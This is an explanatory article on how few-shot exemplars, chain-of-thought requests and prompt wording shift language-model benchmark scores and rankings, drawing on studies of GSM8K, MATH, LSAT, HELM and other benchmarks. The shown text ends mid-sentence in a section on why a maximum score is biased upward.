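Exemplars still influence the replies of models like Llama 3.1 8B, even when they don't improve average accuracy. About one in seven of that model's GSM8K results changed depending on whether the prompt included exemplars. "Ignore" is therefore also too strong a word, because a model that ignored its exemplars would give the same answers with and without them, at least under greedy decoding.

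### Older, smaller and base models

Exemplars did raise the scores of some weaker models under the corrected rule, so those gains can't come from answers that the old rule missed. Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, improved significantly, as did the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. But Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no exemplars. Size alone can't explain which models benefit, because Qwen2.5-1.5B has less than a quarter as many parameters as the two older models. The team suggests that the older models had learned fewer reasoning patterns in training. This would also explain why exemplars with more steps helped the models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2022 but did almost nothing for Qwen2.5.

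All of these models are instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions). Cheng and colleagues left out base models because the base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions in early tests.

Such behaviour is a good reason to keep exemplars for base models. A base model treats a request to put the answer in a box as more text to continue, and could continue it with another request or a question. Several solved problems in a row make it much clearer that a solution should come next, what it should look like and where it should end. Evaluators still rely on exemplars for this, for example in *Olmo 3* and *Limite 1B*.

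The choice of exemplars therefore still affects a base model's score, as it did for PaLM in 2022. If a developer tests a base model with eight exemplars and its instruction-tuned version with none, the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

### Outside mathematics

Exemplars may be unusually easy to do without in mathematics, because the model only has to reason and write down a number. Sprague and colleagues ran the same instruction-tuned models with and without exemplars on a wider range of tasks. They concluded that few-shot and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts perform similarly and help on largely the same tasks, but their detailed results are less uniform. The table gives percentage accuracies for six of the ten models on general knowledge (MMLU), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) and reading passages from the Law School Admission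 Test (LSAT). All the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | MMLU, no exemplars | MMLU, five | CommonsenseQA, no exemplars | CommonsenseQA, seven | LSAT reading, no exemplars | LSAT reading, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 |
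| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81.3 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.9 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 77.3 |

Exemplars raised the scores of eight of the ten models on MMLU and eight on CommonsenseQA, usually by 1 to 3 points. This somewhat conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' results, though the exemplars may only have shown the models which of several defensible answers a benchmark prefers, or made their answers easier to extract. Sprague and colleagues adjusted the extraction rules to keep extraction failures rare, but they didn't test what caused the gains.

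The losses are larger than the gains. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by almost 11 points on the LSAT passages and Mistral 7B's by 9, while the biggest models lost nothing. Each of these exemplars may include a long passage, and small models may process the extra text poorly. Llama 2 7B scored 18.2% on CommonsenseQA, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It scored 19.2% when its exemplars had no rationales, so something about the few-shot format probably caused the low scores, rather than the rationales.

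### Exemplars that lower the scores of reasoning models

Even when exemplars don't raise a model's score, the choice of prompt may still matter, because exemplars may lower the score, some more than others. An evaluator who keeps using the benchmark-standard prompt would then underestimate some models more than others. The evidence for this is strongest for reasoning models.

Developers of these models have warned against exemplars. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek evaluated its reasoning model without exemplars because it was concerned that few-shot chain-of-thought prompts could hurt the model's performance. OpenAI advised against asking its own reasoning models for a chain of thought, since they already produce one, and warned that exemplars or other added material might not help and could make the results worse, as *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori,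 Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports.

Nori and colleagues tested this on o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no exemplars, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt. In an experiment with three runs per prompt, adding five exemplars significantly lowered its score. On the other medical benchmarks, the effect varied but was negative on average. The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model.

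The exemplars in this test probably had no rationales, because the template goes straight from the answer options to the answer. The result therefore concerns solved questions in general, not written reasoning. It also comes from a single early model. Because some MedQA questions are faulty, there was little room to improve above 96%.

Although o1-preview didn't need to be shown how to reason, another of their experiments shows that the prompt could still affect how much reasoning it did. One prompt said that the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as quickly as possible, while the other told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced much more hidden reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning.

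### Long, closely matched solutions

*From Harm to Help* gives exemplars a better chance to be useful by using long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and retrieving the problems most similar to each test question from a collection of 114,000. The team tested five open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and the 30-problem 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

All five models did worse with exemplars on both benchmarks, and more exemplars meant larger losses. On AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and 4 to 8 with three. A loss of 6 points on AIME is only about two problems, but chance is unlikely to explain why every model declined on both tests. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the style of the exemplars must have been familiar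 to them.

One of the two causes the paper proposes is that the model confuses a similar problem with the one it has to solve and copies steps from it. In the paper's example, both problems involve the digits 1 to 8. The model copies the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18, and applies it to a question about numbers divisible by 22.

That example is unconvincing, because the borrowed step is correct if the number uses each digit once. For a number divisible by 11, the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions must differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must also be even. It can't be 22, because the sums would then be 29 and 7, and four different digits add up to at least 10. The difference is therefore 0, and both sums are 18. The model may have gone wrong later, for instance by not making the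 last digit even.

The other proposed cause is that the model fails to carry over the useful part of a solution. In one example, the exemplar is about people who may not sit next to each other, and it lists every forbidden pair. The test problem only forbids a person from having neighbours on both sides, so the model should have listed forbidden groups of three. Instead, it applied the exemplar's stricter rule.

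To find out where the harm occurs, Wang, Liang and colleagues let two of the models reason with one exemplar in the prompt, then removed it before the models wrote their final answers. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it, so the exemplar had evidently made the reasoning worse as well as the final answer step.

The team then built Insight-to-Solve, which uses exemplars more indirectly. The model compares the exemplar's problem with the new one, notes which strategies should carry over, and solves the new problem from those notes without seeing the exemplar's solution. Three open models averaged 47.8% on AIME with this method and 42.7% without exemplars.

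The method also uses more computation, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote over three replies, which averaged 45.8%. The remaining 2-point difference is less than one AIME problem. On GPQA Diamond, the method averaged 51.1% and the vote 50.9%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the extra computation. The experiments don't include the same procedure without an exemplar, so they don't show how much the exemplar contributed.

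### Three prompts without exemplars

Leaving out exemplars avoids these losses, but the evaluator still has to choose the wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared three prompts, none described as containing exemplars, on eight reasoning models. The minimal prompt asks only for the answer. The structured prompt tells the model that it is an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gives it a method for analysing each question. The letter-only prompt tells the model to respond with only the letter of the answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,037 questions from ten past tests.

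| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. Even the letter-only prompt didn't noticeably lower scores, whereas PaLM in 2022 did far worse without written reasoning. A reasoning model reasons before the visible reply, so restricting the reply doesn't remove the reasoning. When Ku switched off this hidden reasoning, GPT-5 lost 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5, more than either lost with any change of prompt.

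A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that prompts are equivalent, so Ku also tested whether the data could rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Each model had nine tests, covering every pair of prompts on logical reasoning, on reading and on both together. The data ruled out a difference that large in all nine tests for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two small models, because their answers varied too much from run to run. A moderate effect of wording therefore remains possible for the small models.

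The only significant difference within a section was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on logical reasoning with the structured prompt than with the other two. With eight models and two sections, the probability of a result that extreme appearing somewhere by chance is about 13%.

The large models' scores also had little room to differ between prompts. GPT-5 missed only about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the minimal prompt, and a harder test might reveal effects that this one can't. Still, on the 77 questions of the official April 2025 test, the models with perfect scores differed between prompts. Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right with the minimal prompt but missed three with the letter-only prompt. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the minimal prompt and none with either of the others.

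## When a change of prompt reverses a ranking

On the April 2025 LSAT, Kimi K2 Thinking led DeepSeek-R1 by one question with Ku's minimal prompt. With the letter-only prompt, Kimi answered three fewer questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered one more, which put DeepSeek-R1 ahead by three. If both scores had dropped by three, Kimi would still have been ahead.

More generally, suppose that model A leads model B by g points, and that a new prompt changes A's score by a and B's by b. B overtakes A if

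b − a > g

A change of prompt can reverse a ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. A prompt that lowers every score by ten points leaves the ranking unchanged, but a one-point drop for a single model can be enough to reverse it. The same applies when two prompting methods are compared on one model. A reversal can also be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 led under both prompts on the 1,037 questions of Ku's ten past tests, by 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the reversal on the shorter test probably means very little.

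### Models with similar scores

Suppose two models both have a prompt spread of s, and r is the correlation between their scores across prompts. The gap between them then varies from prompt to prompt, with

standard deviation of the gap = s · √(2(1 − r))

If each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts and the two models' scores are uncorrelated, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A model that leads by 2 points on average would then trail under about 24% of prompts, assuming the gaps are normally distributed. It would trail under about 16% if the correlation were 0.5, and about 1% if it were 0.9. So even a large spread across prompts may not change a ranking if prompts affect both models in the same way.

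Whether a ranking reverses also depends on the gap between the models' scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a similar case in which the judges of the replies change instead of the prompts. Replacing expert annotators with crowd workers moved six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. From the variation in these shifts, the paper calculates that any two models less than 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of trading places. None of the six did, but when the researchers resampled the test items, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. Reversals would be more likely on a longer leaderboard, where the scores would be closer together. A mix of strong and weak models, like the seven that Hua and colleagues ranked, will keep most of its order because the gaps are larger.

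When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can greatly change a model's rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models under several prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, only 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models, but individual models moved by up to seven places. If the models were evenly spaced, 0.017 apart, a shift of 0.034 would only bring a model level with the one two places away. But scores were closer together in the middle of the table, where a shift of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to move a model several places.

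Changing the prompt can also change which model ranks first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ranks 12 models under 26 evaluation configurations. Gemma 4 31B comes first in 16 of them, Qwen3 14B in eight, and two other models in one each. The prompt template determines which of the two main leaders comes first. Mixtral 8x7B, which comes first once, ranks 11th in the reference configuration, but its rise is due to a different scoring rule.

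### Four models under five prompts

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested four well-known models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a framework whose public leaderboards usually give every model the same fixed prompt. Each model received five kinds of prompt:

- HELM's own prompt has no exemplars and doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.
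- Zero-Shot Predict puts HELM's instruction into the layout of DSPy, a software library for building prompts.
- Zero-Shot CoT uses the DSPy layout and asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- BFRS adds up to three exemplars, which a program selects by random search.
- MIPROv2 selects exemplars and also rewrites the instruction.

The team compared the ranking under HELM's prompt with the ranking by ceiling score, which is each model's best of five results. The order changed on three of the seven benchmarks. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of the pairs of models that swapped places. MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations based on patient notes.

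| Prompt | GSM8K: Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM8K: GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro: o3 Mini | MMLU-Pro: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MedCalc: o3 Mini | MedCalc: Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 77.3 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 83.1 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| BFRS | 84.2 | 90.4 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
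| MIPROv2 | 83.5 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 34.3 | 34.7 |

The GSM8K reversal is the most convincing. Gemini led GPT-4o by 2.9 points on HELM. GPT-4o's best score is 9.6 points above its HELM score, while Gemini's is only 0.2 points above, so GPT-4o leads by 6.5 points when their best scores are compared. That lead is more than four standard errors, although Gemini's original lead could have been due to chance.

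On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt, and Claude led by 2.2 at the ceiling. Each score has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, so neither lead is secure. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini had a real 13-point lead with HELM's prompt. Claude's 0.6-point lead at the ceiling is negligible, so the useful finding is that the gap closed. Ceiling scores are also slightly inflated, because the team picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions.

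HELM's prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, so these comparisons combine the effects of adding step-by-step reasoning and rewording the prompt. Reasoning explains nearly all of the difference on MedCalc-Bench, where Claude scored about 21% with both prompts that don't ask for it and 34% to 35% with all three that do. On GSM8K, however, GPT-4o overtook Gemini even with Zero-Shot Predict, which doesn't ask for reasoning and gives the same instruction as HELM's prompt in a different layout. The change of layout raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points and lowered Gemini's by 6.7.

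Something other than mathematical ability probably affected the GSM8K scores. An expanded version of the paper adds two open models, and one of them, the small Qwen3 4B, scores 88.7% with Zero-Shot CoT, compared with 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which might have cut off longer solutions. If so, models that wrote long solutions would have lost the most, and a prompt that shortened a model's solutions would have raised its score.

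### The prompt optimisers

BFRS and MIPROv2 automate the search for good exemplars. BFRS (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search) first runs the model on training questions and keeps the replies that score well as candidate exemplars. It then draws random sets of up to three candidates, tests each set on held-out validation questions, and keeps the best-scoring set. In this experiment it had 16 trials.

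MIPROv2 collects candidate exemplars in the same way. A language model then proposes new instructions from a summary of the dataset, some exemplars and the results of earlier trials. MIPROv2 uses the scores so far to predict which combination of instruction and exemplars is worth trying next. It had 13 trials. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions.

Both chose their winning prompts using very few questions. The validation groups had at most 100, and a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.6 points. The MMLU-Pro group had 35, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at a score of 75%. With that much noise, a prompt may win the search by luck.

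### The three chain-of-thought prompts compared

Averaged over the four models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was 64.6% with HELM's prompt, 64.9% with Zero-Shot Predict and 68.5% with Zero-Shot CoT. The optimisers added about 1,700 tokens to each prompt but raised the average only to 68.6%. Once the models were reasoning step by step, including exemplars in the prompt barely changed the average.

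The rankings were also fairly stable. The four models form six pairs, which gives 42 comparisons across the seven benchmarks. Only three change order between Zero-Shot CoT, BFRS and MIPROv2, and in those three neither model ever leads by more than 1.1 points.

A steady average can still hide changes in individual scores. GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA was 52.5% with Zero-Shot CoT and 47.8% with MIPROv2. In the expanded version, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% on MMLU-Pro with both Zero-Shot CoT and BFRS, but 56.5% with MIPROv2. It led Qwen3 4B by 2.3 points with Zero-Shot CoT and trailed it by 12.1 with MIPROv2. MIPROv2 needs at least 200 examples to work as intended and had only 70 here, so it may have picked a bad prompt.

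Another optimiser, GEPA, reversed a clear lead on the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o with all five original prompts, and its lead with Zero-Shot CoT was 7.7 points. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Gemini 69.5%. Some of GEPA's prompts may not have asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the reversal may not be between two chain-of-thought prompts.

Aali and colleagues originally offered a mathematical reason why reasoning should make prompts matter less. A model reads question x under prompt p, writes a reasoning path τ, and gives an answer y. If the answer depends only on the question and the path, then for two prompts p and p′

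‖P(y | x, p) − P(y | x, p′)‖ ≤ ‖P(τ | x, p) − P(τ | x, p′)‖

where the bars measure the largest difference in probability that the two prompts give to any set of outcomes. Answers can't change more than paths do, because many paths lead to the same answer. The most likely answer stays the same if the left side is less than half its lead over the runner-up. If one answer has a probability of 70% and the next 20%, a new prompt would have to shift at least 25 percentage points of probability to change the favourite.

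The inequality is correct under that assumption, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Two prompts can produce very different paths, in which case the limit is too loose to rule anything out. The argument also depends on the paper's assumption that reasoning increases the favourite's lead. And the experiments ran at temperature 0, so each model followed a single path instead of averaging over many. The expanded version presents the low sensitivity only as an empirical finding.

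### Two Gemma models on MATH

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared seven newer open models under a zero-shot prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt without exemplars and a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. They ranked the models by a weighted average over four benchmarks. The rank correlations between prompts were high, at 0.93 to 0.96, but the top two models still swapped places. Gemma 4 26B came first with the zero-shot prompt, and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B came first with the other two. With seven models, a single swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.964.

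The separate benchmarks moved more. These are the two models' accuracies, in per cent, on 238 questions from GSM8K and 238 from the three easiest levels of MATH:

| Prompt | GSM8K: 26B | GSM8K: E4B | MATH: 26B | MATH: E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.4 | 79.0 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Chain-of-thought, no exemplars | 78.2 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 68.1 | 75.2 | 57.1 | 69.3 |

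On MATH, the larger model led by 6.3 points with the zero-shot prompt and trailed by 12.2 with the few-shot one. The gap shifted by 18.5 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. About half of the shift came from adding the exemplars and half from asking for reasoning. The same exemplars raised one model's score and lowered the other's, which is the easiest way for a ranking to reverse.

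Answer extraction may account for some of the larger Gemma model's losses, though Manik and Wang don't attribute them to it. Another model in the comparison, Phi-4-Reasoning, scored at most 4.2% on GSM8K because the program found no final answer in at least 95% of its replies. With more lenient extraction, it scored 44% to 51%. The Gemma model could have had a milder version of the same problem.

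### Ranking models by their chain-of-thought gain

Researchers also rank models by how much they gain from step-by-step reasoning. That gain depends on both the prompt that asks for reasoning and the prompt that asks for a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that the direct-answer prompt can matter far more than the template.

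The evaluators tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, using 24 randomly drawn templates that varied the instructions and separators. Each model answered every question in three ways under each template. In one condition, it was given the instruction "Let's think step by step." In the requested baseline, the evaluators asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, they began the reply themselves by opening an answer box, then cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

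Two randomly chosen templates ranked 92% to 96% of model pairs in the same order by chain-of-thought gain. Switching from the requested baseline to the forced one reversed the order of 18% to 21% of pairs. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

A follow-up on six templates changed one part of the prompt at a time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that changed order.

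| Change | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline to forced baseline | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Wording of the request for a direct answer | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| The same rewording under the forced baseline | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Template, requested baseline | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Wording of "Let's think step by step", requested baseline | 1.7 | 1.9 |

This happens because many models write out their working even when told not to. On GSM8K, 43% of the answers requested without working ran past 16 tokens, and the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of these long answers and about 1% of the short ones. A model that reasons in its direct answers already gets part of the benefit of reasoning, so asking it to reason adds less.

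If w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long, its two gains are related roughly by

gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced baseline

Suppose model A gains 60 points over its forced answers and model B gains 40. If A writes long answers 80% of the time when asked for short ones, and B does so 10% of the time, their gains over the requested baseline are about 12 and 36. B now appears to benefit more from reasoning, even though neither model's mathematical ability has changed.

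The effect was strong for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the team ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for the answer alone, it gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Its chain-of-thought gain was 16.0 points over the forced baseline but 2.7 over the requested one, for which the formula predicts 3.4.

Across the 406 pairs formed by the 29 models, the formula reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It didn't help on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long answer is often just a long name. The forced baseline is also imperfect, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. One Qwen model scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when the evaluators began its reply and 36.2% when they only asked for the answer.

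These results also cast doubt on calling the HELM baseline "no chain of thought". HELM's prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, but the models probably wrote some out anyway. Llama 3.1 70B scored 34% on GSM8K in the forced condition, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.1% with HELM's prompt. Llama 3.3 almost certainly wrote out its working, and the other models that scored above 80% may have done so too.

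None of the 24 templates contained exemplars, so the 92% to 96% agreement between them applies only to instructions and layout. It doesn't measure how often two sets of worked solutions would rank the models in the same order.

### Five exemplars that help and harm

In a separate experiment, Ariel and colleagues tested exemplars that showed only questions and answers, with no rationales. Using five of them changed average accuracy on GSM8K by −5.67 points under the requested baseline and by +2.87 points under the forced one, with the same models and exemplars in both cases.

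Under the requested baseline, the exemplars gave the models some help with the task or its format, but they also showed five bare answers, which the models imitated. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Models that had been working problems out now mostly guessed, and this lowered their scores more than the help raised them. The forced baseline left no room for working, so there the exemplars only helped.

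With one wording of the request, average GSM8K accuracy was 8.0 points higher in the requested condition than in the forced one. Subtracting those 8.0 points from the 2.9-point benefit gives a loss of 5.1 points, close to the measured loss of 5.7. The effect also varied between models depending on how much they had been reasoning, and the two baselines ranked 181 of 406 model pairs (45%) differently.

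On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of exemplars appeared to raise accuracy by 21.7 points when the scoring program accepted only answers in the requested format. The gain was 1.4 points when the program also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. The exemplars had mostly taught the models to put the answer in a box.

A claim about which models benefit from a technique can therefore depend on a prompt that readers hardly notice. Researchers have reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought prompting. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, it held in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. They also list 25 published claims about which models gain most from some technique.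 The list clearly shows several wordings of the same technique for only two of these claims, and four papers don't state how many prompts they used.

### Comparing prompting methods

When one prompting method outscores another on the same model, part of the published gain may come from the exemplars its developers happened to use, because each method is usually tested with a single prompt set. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and each method's exemplars are an independent draw from the possible sets. The gap between their scores would then exceed the prompt spread about half the time, and twice the spread about one time in six. A gain smaller than the spread therefore can't establish which method is better.

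LaMDA's scores on GSM8K had a spread of 2.2 points across prompts. Other models will have different spreads, but Auto-CoT's 1-point lead over the hand-written exemplars with text-davinci-002 looks too small to be strong evidence that Auto-CoT is better. Methods tested with the same exemplars are easier to compare, because much of the exemplars' effect cancels.

Even a method without exemplars comes with a particular wording. Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, compared nine zero-shot reasoning prompts and a direct prompt on six models. They used 198 multiple-choice questions from six datasets and scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For GPT-4, the best prompt, a sentence that proposes working step by step to make certain of the answer, scored 0.83. The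 other reasoning prompts scored between 0.74 and 0.80, and the direct prompt scored 0.71. The 95% intervals extend about 0.07 either way, so those of all nine reasoning prompts overlap. (All the prompts faced the same questions, so a question-by-question test might still have separated some of them.)

The best prompt also depended on the model and the dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the older "Let's think step by step", and two other models did best with a prompt that asks for every detail to be spelled out. Averaged over models, a prompt that starts by rephrasing the question scored 0.42 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, while the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 scored 0.32. On OpenBookQA the order reversed, with 0.61 for the rephrasing prompt and 0.74 for GPT-4's best prompt.

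Two of the prompts differ only in whether the sentence that worked best with GPT-4 comes before or after the question. With davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the prompt scored 0.53 with the sentence after the question and 0.33 with it before. These were the best and worst scores among the ten prompts, and their intervals don't overlap. Two people testing step-by-step reasoning on this model, each with a different version, would have reached opposite conclusions. For most of the other models, the position made little difference.

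The ranking of prompts can change even when their wording stays fixed. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeated prompt comparisons with different random seeds and small samples of questions. The rankings were especially unstable on GSM8K. Different prompts came first under different seeds, even where the full rankings were fairly similar.

### Re-tests of published methods

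*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retests several well-known prompting techniques. The largest improvement from chain-of-thought prompting on any of its benchmarks was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper that introduced "Let's think step by step" had reported an average improvement of about 36%.

The gain in the re-test could be small because the models were reasoning in both conditions, rather than because reasoning had stopped helping. The re-test compared the technique with unmodified questions, which leave a model free to reason. When Ariel and colleagues left out any instruction about showing working, all the answers on GSM8K were long.

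Few tests vary the exemplars themselves. A convincing test would run two prompting methods with several independently chosen exemplar sets each and count how often the ranking changes. No study discussed here does exactly that. The closest is Wei and colleagues' experiment with LaMDA, in which full rationales scored higher than a bare equation with some exemplar sets and lower with others. Shum and colleagues repeated their search for exemplars, but they had only one hand-written set for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that one way of choosing exemplars narrowly beat the zero-shot prompt, and they attributed the difference to ordinary variation in evaluation.

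Results from different teams can also conflict. On GSM8K, Fu and colleagues' nine-step exemplars scored higher than Annotator A's set, while Shum and colleagues' nine-step exemplars scored lower. Someone who read only one of the two papers would see a clear ranking.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) provides a more direct check. It tests a method that inserts the unstated reasoning behind a document into a model's training text, and compares it with methods that train on the original or paraphrased text. It evaluates the resulting models, which have about a billion parameters, with two prompt sets per benchmark. One has rationales by GPT-4o-mini, and the other is the benchmark's standard prompt (Annotator A's eight exemplars for GSM8K and the four Minerva exemplars for MATH).

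The new method scored highest with both prompt sets. Its lead was larger with the standard prompts because several competing models did worse with them, most of all one trained on paraphrases with added reasoning. On MATH, the two sets contain the same four questions, so the difference in scores there must come from the rationales and their layout.

Reporting only the results with the GPT-4o-mini rationales would have understated the new method's advantage, although those rationales might have been expected to favour it. The researchers generated them with the same instruction that produced some of the method's training text. Using only the standard prompts would have made the competing methods look weaker than they did with the GPT-4o-mini rationales.

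## What a reported score should stand for

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on one benchmark with five sensible prompt sets and gets these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.0 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| B | 79.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.5 |

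If set 1 is the benchmark-standard prompt, B leads by 1.5 points. A leads by 2.0 points on ceiling score, B leads by 3.0 on worst score, and the averages are practically level. With k prompt sets S₁ to Sₖ, and a(M, S) for the accuracy of model M with set S, the four quantities are

fixed-prompt score = a(M, S₁)

average = (1/k) · Σⱼ a(M, Sⱼ)

ceiling score = maxⱼ a(M, Sⱼ)

worst score = minⱼ a(M, Sⱼ)

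As an evaluator tries more prompt sets, the highest score can only rise or stay the same, and the lowest can only fall or stay the same. The highest score from five sets therefore isn't comparable with the highest from fifty. Adding sets doesn't push the average in either direction, but the average does depend on which sets the evaluator counts as reasonable.

### The case for each quantity

Evaluating with a fixed prompt takes little compute and lets anyone compare a new result with old ones without rerunning the old evaluations. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed prompts to compare methods that make models reason in fewer tokens. For the few-shot tests, GPT-4o drafted the exemplars and people checked them. For each dataset and number of exemplars (1, 4, 8 or 12), the team used the same list word for word with every method, so that differences in exemplars could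 not cause gaps between methods.

The average is the best guide to expected use, because someone who writes a reasonable prompt and doesn't test it is in effect drawing one at random. It also depends less on any one odd prompt. A's prompt spread is 2.6 points, so a single random set would typically miss A's long-run average by that much, while the average of five would miss it by about 1.2.

The ceiling score is closer to what people mean by capability. Since A can answer 81.5% of the questions with set 2, its lower score of 74.5% with set 4 seems to be due more to the prompt than to the model. Companies normally look for a good prompt before they release a product, so their customers may get performance near the ceiling. Aali and colleagues make the same argument about HELM, where ranking six models by ceiling score changed the order on five of seven benchmarks.

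The worst score matters most to people who need reliability and can't test prompts, such as someone with a single question and no answer key. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue for using it as a lower bound. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user request in a set, corrected them by hand, and measured how often a judge preferred a model's reply to GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 32.2% with the original wordings and 29.2% on average, but 9.4% with the worst wordings and 54.9% with the best.

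These extremes are much further apart than A's 74.5% and 81.5% partly because Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged. Suppose three prompts each fail on a different one of three questions. Every prompt scores 67%, but taking the worst result for each question gives 0%, and taking the best gives 100%. Randomness in the replies has a similar effect. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording, would get all eleven of eleven attempts right only 9% of the time. A worst-per-question score is therefore a harsh test of consistency, and it is different from the worst score of a whole prompt set.

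An evaluator can't rely on the same bad prompt to test every model. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and chance alone would give about 1%.

### Why a maximum comes out too high

Every measured score contains some sampling error. When an evaluator picks the highest of several scores, the winner is likely to be a prompt that was lucky with the test questions, so its measured accuracy tends to exceed its true accuracy. If k prompts are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the average excess is

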